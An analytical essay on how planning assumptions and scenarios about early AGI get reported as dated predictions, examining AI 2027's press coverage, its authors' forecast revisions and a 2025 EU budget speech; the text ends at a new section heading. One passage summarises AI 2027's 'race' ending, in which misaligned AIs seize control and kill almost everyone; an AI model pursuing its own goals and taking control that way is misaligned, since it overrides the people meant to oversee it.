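# When planning for early AGI is heard as predicting it: the cost to the credibility of AI risk warnings

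## Planning assumptions, scenarios and forecasts about AGI

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence often say "assume AGI by 2030", or something close to it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The phrase has three common uses. A research manager may use it as a planning assumption, a premise that a team adopts to decide what to prepare, whether or not anyone on the team thinks it likely. A writer may use it as the premise of a scenario, a detailed account of one possible course of events. A speaker may also use it as a forecast, a statement of how likely an event is by a given date, to mean that AGI will probably exist by the end of 2030.

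Only the forecaster is making a claim about how likely AGI is. The planner says "assume" and the scenario writer says "if", but people can easily drop that one word when they repeat the statement. What remains, "AGI by 2030", reads as a prediction. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, listeners who took it for a prediction may think less of the speaker, and perhaps of everyone else who warns about AI.

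Some statements about early AGI are predictions, and listeners are right to hear them that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, counts leaders of frontier AI laboratories among the forecasters who predict that AGI is one to four years away. Someone who makes such a prediction and turns out to be wrong cannot afterwards claim to have only been planning.

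### What a date for AGI refers to

In this field, a timeline is a person's view of when AGI or another AI milestone will arrive. Two people can agree about the pace of progress and still name different years because they mean different things by AGI. Google (2025) described it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The technical paper Google was announcing, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is about Exceptional AGI, a more demanding standard that requires a system to match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system as good as an ordinary professional at most desk work would fit Google's description but would not be Exceptional AGI.

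The wording of a forecasting question can change the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

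Even once AGI is defined, a careful person's timeline spreads probability over many years. The spread is usually lopsided, because there is a limit to how soon AGI can arrive, but it may arrive very late or never. The invented timeline below has that shape.

| AGI first arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 8% | 13% |
| 2029 | 9% | 22% |
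| 2030 | 10% | 32% |
| 2031 | 8% | 40% |
| 2032 | 6% | 46% |
| 2033 | 5% | 51% |
| 2034–2045 | 29% | 80% |
| After 2045, or never | 20% | 100% |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2030. (The 29% for 2034–2045 is spread over twelve years, at about 2.4% each.) The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2033. Someone with this timeline can therefore truthfully call 2030 the most likely year for AGI while also saying that AGI probably won't exist by the end of 2030, since the chance of that is only 32%. A reporter who asks for one year and gets the mode will print 2030, even though the speaker thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the year will end without AGI.

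In early 2026, the median community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in about 2033. Sarma and colleagues caution that the site's criteria for AGI are less demanding than many definitions.

### Why plan for a date that will probably pass

Someone with that timeline could still be right to tell a safety team to assume AGI by 2030. The same reasoning in weather forecasting dates back to the early twentieth century and is called the cost-loss rule. Under this rule, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs one tenth of the loss it guards against, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of the bad weather is above 0.1. People understand that a council gritting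 its roads on a 15% chance of ice is not predicting ice.

The rule follows from comparing average losses with and without preparation. C is the cost of preparing, L is the loss that preparing would prevent, and p is the probability of the harm. Someone who prepares loses C whether or not the harm occurs, while someone who does not prepare loses L with probability p, or p × L on average. Preparing is therefore better on average when C is less than p × L, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

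Suppose that preparing for AGI by 2030 costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, in the same units. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of AGI by 2030 is above 1/20, or 5%. A planner who puts the probability at 3% should not prepare, because the expected loss from doing nothing is only 0.6. At 10% the expected loss is 2, twice the cost of preparing, and at 70% it is 14. This example assumes that AGI would certainly cause the harm if the world were unprepared. If the harm is uncertain, the planner should use the probability of the harm, which is lower than the probability of AGI.

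The planner at 10% and the planner at 70% therefore make the same decision and both tell their teams to assume AGI by 2030, even though the first thinks it very probably won't arrive by then and the second expects it will. A listener who hears only that instruction can infer no more than that the speaker's probability is above 5%, and few listeners know enough about the costs to infer even that.

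A planning assumption also applies only to a particular decision. Someone with the timeline in the table, which gives a 32% chance of AGI by 2030, should assume AGI by 2030 when considering the preparation that costs 1. For a drastic measure that costs 10 and prevents the same loss of 20, the threshold is 50%, so the same person should plan for a later date, even though their forecast hasn't changed.

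Testing methods and trained staff that are ready by 2030 will mostly still be useful if AGI comes in 2040, but a programme designed to deliver them in 2040 would be too late if AGI comes in 2030. So even someone whose median forecast is late has reason to plan for the early date, although that reason is much stronger for some preparations than for others.

The rule, or at least its loose use, has critics. Sarma and colleagues set out the case against giving short timelines too much weight. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and hasty regulation can favour large incumbents over new firms and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure. These effects make C larger than it looks. They add that an argument from lopsided costs can justify almost any amount of precaution if pushed far enough. The arithmetic supports this, since a loss of 10,000 and a cost of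 1 give a threshold of only 0.01%. So the larger the catastrophe a speaker has in mind, the less their planning date reveals about when they expect AGI. Someone who fears human extinction could say "assume 2030" while holding nearly any timeline.

We also can't check the planner's judgement the way a meteorologist would. Palmer and Richardson have users look back over a season of forecasts to see whether they benefited from acting on them. AGI will arrive at most once, and if it hasn't arrived by a given date, that alone doesn't show whether someone who planned for a 10% chance of it was prudent or reckless.

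### Planning statements from 2025 and 2026

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have published one of the clearest planning assumptions from an AI company. Their paper lists their background assumptions and gives an "implication" for their work under each. They describe themselves as "highly uncertain" about timelines, but write that "we find it plausible" that powerful AI systems will be developed by 2030. The implication is that their safety measures should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put them in place quickly if it had to. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way developers already train AI models, rather than on some other approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. The 2030 date thus influenced their choice of research, although they gave it no probability. "Plausible" could describe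 a 10% chance or a 50% chance. They also say that they anticipate risks "even before they start to appear likely", as planners do.

Some reports of the statement dropped its condition and presented it as a forecast, while others kept the uncertainty. Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, ran its item under the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030". Clark was sympathetic and praised the laboratory for its honesty about the difficulty of the problem, so hostility does not explain the shortening. The news article *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report* went further and said that the paper "forecasts the arrival of AGI by 2030". It also quotes the DeepMind team as anticipating Exceptional AGI before the end of the decade, which is much firmer than the wording in the team's list of assumptions. Fortune (2025)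 quoted both the uncertainty and the word "plausible", but then compared 2030 with other laboratories' timelines as though it were one of them. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, called 2030 a possible date and explained how uncertain it was.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Chorev and Predd (2025) present the worst case as an assumption for planning. They argue that before the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but had not planned for the hardest version of what followed. They advise leaders, whether "bullish or bearish" about AI, to be ready for events that might come this decade. They give no probability for these events, and their argument requires only that the events be possible.

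In their 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues come close to stating the cost-loss rule. They write that policies on safety and security "should assume the shorter of plausible timelines", because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to test for it too early. They limit this advice to safety and security. In their view, support for research should continue whatever the timeline, and help for displaced workers can respond to effects that economists observe, provided that governments build the machinery beforehand. They compare the use of AGI forecasts with defence planning, in which a crisis over Taiwan gets a full plan even if officials think it improbable. But they also treat the recent movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as real evidence, and this is part of why they plan for the short end of the range. A reader who concluded that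 RAND expects AGI fairly soon would therefore be misreading the recommendation, but understandably.

Scenarios are harder to classify because a good one is full of dates and reads like a history of the future. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, publishes several side by side. In one of them, "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and never becomes general. The scenarios contradict one another, so readers are unlikely to mistake the whole set for a forecast. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, discusses scenario modelling for strategy separately from short-term predictions for day-to-day decisions.

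A single scenario with a year in it has no such protection, so its authors have to rely on a disclaimer. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027, published a second scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, repeated the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), as did Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

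The disclaimer is accurate about the plan, but it may not cover the other year in the document. According to the announcement, superintelligence would have come "in 2030, to be precise" had the two governments not acted, and this is the group's picture of what happens by default. Alexander also describes the year-by-year account as what the best AI forecasters predict would follow if America made only good choices. The recommendation therefore contains conditional predictions. If governments do nothing and 2030 passes without superintelligence, a critic could fairly count that against the default prediction, though not against the plan. The critic would first have to establish how confident the group had been in that year.

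Someone judging these statements in 2031 would need to apply a different test to each kind. A forecaster who gave AGI a 70% chance by 2030 would lose some credibility if it had not arrived, but not all, since 30% outcomes are not rare. A planner should be judged on the odds and likely consequences as they stood when the planner chose the date. A scenario should be judged on whether its later steps follow from its premise, and that remains largely unsettled if the premise never came true. In practice, few people will keep the original wording for five years, and most will judge what they remember hearing.

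Any damage to trust happens in stages. Someone makes a statement about AGI that mentions a year, and a journalist, official or sceptic hears it, with or without the condition attached to it. When that year arrives, people judge whether the speaker was wrong, by a definition of AGI that the speaker may not have used. Their verdict affects how they receive the next warning about AI, and perhaps whether anyone is willing to give it.

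## How news reports turned the AI 2027 scenario into a dated prediction

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, its first scenario, in April 2025. By January 2026, newspapers were reporting that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put back the date on which AI might destroy humanity. The group keeps a public record of its past forecasts, so we can compare those reports with what the authors believed at the time.

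Eli Lifland, another co-author, describes the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in 2026. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. Early in 2027 the leading American company comes close to automating all of its coding, its AIs speed up research on their own successors, and by December it has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AIs with goals of their own take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company is more careful and humanity narrowly survives.

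### What the authors claimed in April 2025

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) opened *AI 2027* by predicting that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They called the scenario their "best guess" about what that might look like and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy". They also called it one of many possible futures and compared the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They thought the attempt worthwhile because a full picture raises questions that people would otherwise miss, and because concrete predictions let others check years later who was right.

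A footnote in AI 2027 gives its authors' view of the year. A commenter quotes it in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong. It says that the authors disagree somewhat about timelines, that their median date for AGI is "somewhat longer" than the scenario's, and that the scenario shows "something like our mode". In other words, they thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AGI, but that AGI would probably come later. The footnote gives no figures but refers readers to a supplementary forecast. As the commenter remembered it, that forecast included the medians of its own authors, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, but not Kokotajlo's.

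*Introducing AI 2027*, the launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the project began. Scott Alexander subtitled the post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really expected events to move as fast as the scenario described and answered "Sort of no". The team kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

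The remark about annoyance is close to what Lifland told AXRP. He said the team could easily adjust the scenario's figures for computing power late in the project, but moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

According to the group's record of past statements, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for AGI from December 2022 to January 2025. The team began the first draft in January 2024, so when they chose the year, he thought there was an even chance of AGI by about that date. By publication he thought AGI would more likely come after 2027, but the title stayed the same.

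*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, predicted a backlash and attributed it largely to people not being "prediction-literate". The writer wished AI 2027 had warned of the backlash somewhere more visible than its first footnote. The writer also guessed that most of its authors gave superintelligence well under a 90% chance of arriving even by 2045, which few people would have guessed from the title alone.

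### The stories of January 2026

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He said the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November the authors added a paragraph to the introduction of the AI 2027 site "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been later. This put the footnote's information in the main text more than seven months after publication.

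At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model, with a website showing its predicted dates. News stories followed within weeks. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The trade site eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), with a second headline about a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end.

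The business magazine Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". A blog post with the same title (19 January 2026) appears to reproduce the story. It begins by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, AI kills humanity in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) killing every human at less than 50%, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. The blog post also says that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2034.

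AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded to this coverage. It complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that its authors were once confident that some AI milestone would be reached in 2027. It also objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror had measured the change by comparing the old most likely year with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median. The Post had also compared the old year with Kokotajlo's new median. The article also said that the same four outlets had attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when the site was using Lifland's settings.

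They accepted some of the blame. Comparing a mode with a median was wrong, they wrote, but "tricky", because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default, although the original page had named Lifland. In a comment on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them said the group had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

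The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* supports the complaint about the comparison. It correctly described 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines had been longer than that when it published. But it then reported that the model's estimates were now the 2030s for autonomous coding, "rather than 2027", and 2034 for superintelligence, as if the old and new dates were the same kind of estimate. It also mentioned "about a three-year delay" without explaining how that fit the gap between late 2027 and 2034.

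The complaint about Lifland's settings is weaker in this case. The Independent attributed the 2034 date to the group's model, without saying whose settings had produced it, and separately gave Kokotajlo's own prediction as "around 2030".

The story also has two faults that the authors didn't list. The Independent presented Kokotajlo's remark about slower progress as an explanation of the December revision, but he made the remark in November, before the new model came out. The "last technology" in the headline comes from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the newspaper that he disagreed with the scenario's timeline. Barez said AI could be the last technology humanity builds "if we don't figure out alignment", meaning how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The headline omitted that condition and attached his words to a "doom timeline".

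### How far the dates had moved

The table shows the proper comparisons beside the mixed ones. A date given only as a year is taken as the middle of that year, which is the authors' own practice.

| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, old and new | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
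| Lifland's median for AGI, old and new | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's old most likely year and his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years |
| Superintelligence in the scenario and in the new model on Lifland's settings | December 2027 | 2034 | about 6½ years |

Kokotajlo's median was already a year later than his mode when the scenario came out, so comparing his old mode with his new median overstates the delay by a year. The jump from 2027 to 2034 comes from comparing two different people's estimates, which are also of different kinds. Lifland had not expected even AGI by 2027; his median for it was 2031 when the scenario came out.

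A median can also move further than a mode. If a forecaster becomes less sure that AGI is close and shifts some probability to the 2030s and 2040s, the median moves later, but the most likely year may hardly change. Something like this seems to have happened to Kokotajlo. Before the group's later updates, Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is higher than readers would have expected from reports that he was abandoning 2027.

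The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years in nine months, so the expected date was moving away faster than time was passing. Critics could fairly question how useful such a forecast was, but they could not fairly say that he had once been sure of 2027 or that he had moved his date by seven years.

### Was it misheard?

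AI 2027 was a forecast written as a story, and readers were right to treat it as a forecast. The authors said that they were predicting, and invited people to check later who had been right. The site's description for search engines is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast". Lifland told AXRP that on the most important points the team tried to say what it thought most likely, and he called AI 2027 a "predictive scenario". The team was less confident about the finer details. For instance, it had to give its fictional AI particular goals, and Lifland recalled that the team thought those exact goals perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

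In their reply to the newspapers, the authors also made a planning argument. They listed beliefs they had held since April 2025, including that AGI and superintelligence might come soon, "and thus we should be prepared for them to be built soon". This is the cost-loss rule without the numbers, so moving the forecasts later did little to weaken the case for preparing. But the authors can't use that case to excuse the forecast, because they made the forecast too.

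Many readers thought the AI 2027 team was more confident than it was. An accurate one-line report in April 2025 would have said that a group of forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI but expected it to take longer, which is hard to turn into a headline. Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because it worried about seeming overconfident. The two endings showed that the team was unsure how the story would end, but superhuman AI still arrived in 2027 in both.

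Because AI 2027 offered a forecast, critics could also examine its method, and some found real faults. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal with exposing problems in the group's timelines model, although he thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of work. The group corrected the model, which helped move Lifland's own median forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, six months before the newspapers took an interest.

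### The argument over the title

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's name had made people focus on the arrival date more than the team expected. He thought this was good on the whole, because many readers came to see that AGI could arrive quickly. But some fixated on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median estimate.

In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a commenter described shaking their head at the title AI 2027, which was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". The commenter thought that the scenario's authors had gained something in the short term at the expense of more cooperative people. The December 2025 post had asked forum readers to challenge Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had relied on bad timelines.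 Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He was almost certainly the commenter too, because the comment replies to someone who had just mentioned the commenter's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, and Yudkowsky made that bet.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not complained about the title at the time because he thought objecting would have no effect. Kokotajlo disagreed, replying that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another title if he had complained before the launch. Kokotajlo himself had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year.

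Another commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* doubted that the title would matter much. If AI had clearly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the year against the authors, and if it hadn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. Another reply argued that people who really believe AGI is close should say so loudly, to convey the urgency and to let others correct them if it doesn't come. A member of the team added that AI 2027 was obviously not a confident prediction, and that the website had clearly said so.

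For the first seven months, readers of the website could learn that 2027 was a mode only by opening a footnote. The unfavourable stories came out almost two years before the end of 2027, when the authors had revised a forecast but had not yet missed a date. The argument about "AI 2029" is therefore also wrong to assume that credibility suffers only once the named year arrives. A later year in the title could have been treated the same way. A title with no year would have given reporters less to work with, although it might also have attracted fewer readers.

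### The forecasts since January 2026

Within weeks of the newspaper stories, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. It scored each measurable prediction for pace, with 1 meaning that progress matched the scenario's pace. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

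Individual results varied a good deal. The scenario had the best AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The result for coding time horizons, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, depended on the baseline. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error.

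The authors graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of the results. They preferred the 65% figure, which averages over categories, to the 75% given by a simple average over all the individual predictions. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they calculated, progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

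By April, their forecasts had begun to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasts moved partly because time horizons were growing faster than the group had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that they doubled every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task an automated coder would need to be able to handle.

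In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

| Median date for an automated coder | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The medians don't show how unsure the forecasters still were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. A newspaper that printed "November 2027" or "January 2030" as the group's date would have chosen one forecaster over the other and left out most of what each of them thought.

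The August forecasts were also conditional on AI development going as fast as was technically feasible. The authors presented this as a clarification of what they had been forecasting, but Kokotajlo's "around 2030" on X hadn't included it. The condition is sensible to state because an unconditional forecast would have to include the chance that governments or companies decide to slow down, which is a different question from how hard the technology is. Sceptics may still suspect that a condition stated this late is there to provide an excuse.

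On 10 November 2026 the group returned to a 2027 forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was a response to a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

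All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, at between 35% and 65% by the end of 2027, so not all of them thought AGI would probably arrive by then. They warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

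The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depends on there being "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition given in brackets in the same sentence. The authors then argued for such a slowdown, preferably an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies took that advice, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not count against the forecast. But the authors themselves dropped the condition and changed "likely" to "will" in the post's title, which continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

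The headlines that followed didn't restore the condition about a slowdown. Two days later, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), whose full headline means roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: super AI researcher may arrive next year". The article itself did state the condition, and it described METR's 80% as a highly uncertain, subjective guess. On 19 November, the American site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". Neither that headline nor the summary line mentioned a slowdown. "Superintelligent AI" is also a later milestone than the superhuman researcher that the AI Futures authors had said was likely in 2027.

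## How officials act on AI dates and how they dismiss them

Politicians also use predicted dates for advanced AI, usually to justify a decision. In May 2025 the president of the European Commission cited a very early date to argue for a more flexible EU budget. In August 2025 two White House advisers declared that events had refuted people who expected AGI or superintelligence soon. In both cases the argument about credibility began before any of the predicted dates had arrived.

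### A date in a budget speech

The European Union plans its spending seven years at a time, and its budget for 2021 to 2027 is worth €1.2 trillion. In *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues*, Strupczewski (2025) reported for Reuters that 90% of that budget was already committed when governments negotiated it in 2019 and 2020. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the EU's executive, the Commission, wanted the next budget to leave more money free for surprises.

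On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She said that less than 4% of the current budget was flexible, which was far too little because "we simply do not know what we will be facing next". Her first example was AI. At the time of the last budget negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year". She added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so the budget would have to respond fast.

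This argument depended only on expectations having changed a lot since 2019, not on AI approaching human reasoning in 2026, because a government that had committed its money based on the old expectations would now be stuck. If the new date proved as wrong as the old one, that would be another reason for flexibility. The budget she was arguing for doesn't begin until 2028.

The date therefore served as a planning premise, but she worded it as a forecast. "We expect this to happen" is unconditional and gives no probability. She didn't say whose expectations she meant, for 2050 or for 2026, or how anyone would recognise AI approaching human reasoning. Her second example made the same point without naming a year she could be held to. She said storms, floods and heatwaves will become more frequent, but "no one can predict where or when the next one will hit".

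Reuters reported the remark about AI under a headline about the budget and presented it as she had, as a step in the argument for flexibility. People more interested in AI heard a prediction. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website quoted the passage, including the sentence about responding fast, under the headline "President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026", which turned AI that would "approach human reasoning" into "human-level AI". The writer wasn't attacking her, but called the statement "remarkable" and took it as a sign that the range of acceptable opinion on AI policy had shifted.

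### The scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, requested the documents behind the claim. The Commission replied about three months later, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its own departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. One was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The other three were company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

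On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. It had 73 signatories that day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. The blogger peberanek (2025) reproduced much of the text in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. The signatories called her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and said that the executives' remarks were marketing, driven by "profit-motive and ideology". They listed Amodei, Huang and Altman as the Commission's sources but left out Bengio, which made the evidence look more one-sided than it was. Still, three of the four did have a financial interest in high expectations, as L'Indipendente pointed out.

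The signatories said that von der Leyen had undermined Europe's credibility as a "trusted source of scientific knowledge" by repeating the companies' language without an independent check. They said she had also made it harder for Commission staff to judge what AI companies told them, just as the Commission was starting to regulate those companies. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* adds that the Commission also buys AI systems. Both harms are the signatories' opinion, and they offered no measurements of trust in the Commission before and after the speech.

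They also made their complaint in November 2025, before "next year" had begun and the forecast could be tested. They objected to where the claim came from, so their complaint would have stood even if AI had matched human reasoning in 2026. A conditional statement would have been easier to defend. The Commission can justify including a possibility in a budget plan if some well-informed people take it seriously, and Bengio and three company heads might be enough for that. But to say that it *expects* something within a year, the Commission needs evidence that it is likely.

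A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson: "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson said planning had to stay flexible and was "not guessing the future" but "preparing for different scenarios".

This describes the speech's argument fairly but its sentence about AI poorly. The spokesperson could truthfully deny that von der Leyen had predicted *human-level* AI, since she had said only that AI would approach human reasoning. But she had said the Commission expected this in 2026, which is a prediction. When the ICCL asked for evidence, the Commission treated the claim as an estimate backed by experts, and it called the claim scenario planning only after the scientists objected. A listener who already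 distrusted the Commission could reasonably see that explanation as an excuse.

Some coverage of the letter also changed what von der Leyen had said. RTÉ kept her word "approach", but MLex's summary said she had claimed that AI "would reach human-level reasoning by next year". In the Irish technology publication TechCentral, Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, wrote that she had said AI "will reach" human levels of reasoning in 2026. He also dated the speech to the previous week, six months too late, and asked "Superintelligent AI? Really?" The headline on the report by Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, presented her remark as one about superintelligence, a word she never used in the speech. The signatories had used it when criticising the executives.

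Two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that talk of AGI was already costing public money. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also point to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and to a €7 million project to give Commission staff their own generative AI. These examples show enthusiasm for AI, but not that the Commission was acting on a predicted date for AGI, since a government that expected AGI in 2050, or never, might still want data centres and generative AI for its staff.

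With 2026 almost over, von der Leyen's forecast looks much better than her critics expected. AI 2027 now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher next year. Whether AI has "approached" human reasoning depends mostly on what she meant by that. But this doesn't answer the complaint that she had too little evidence in May 2025.

### Washington after GPT-5

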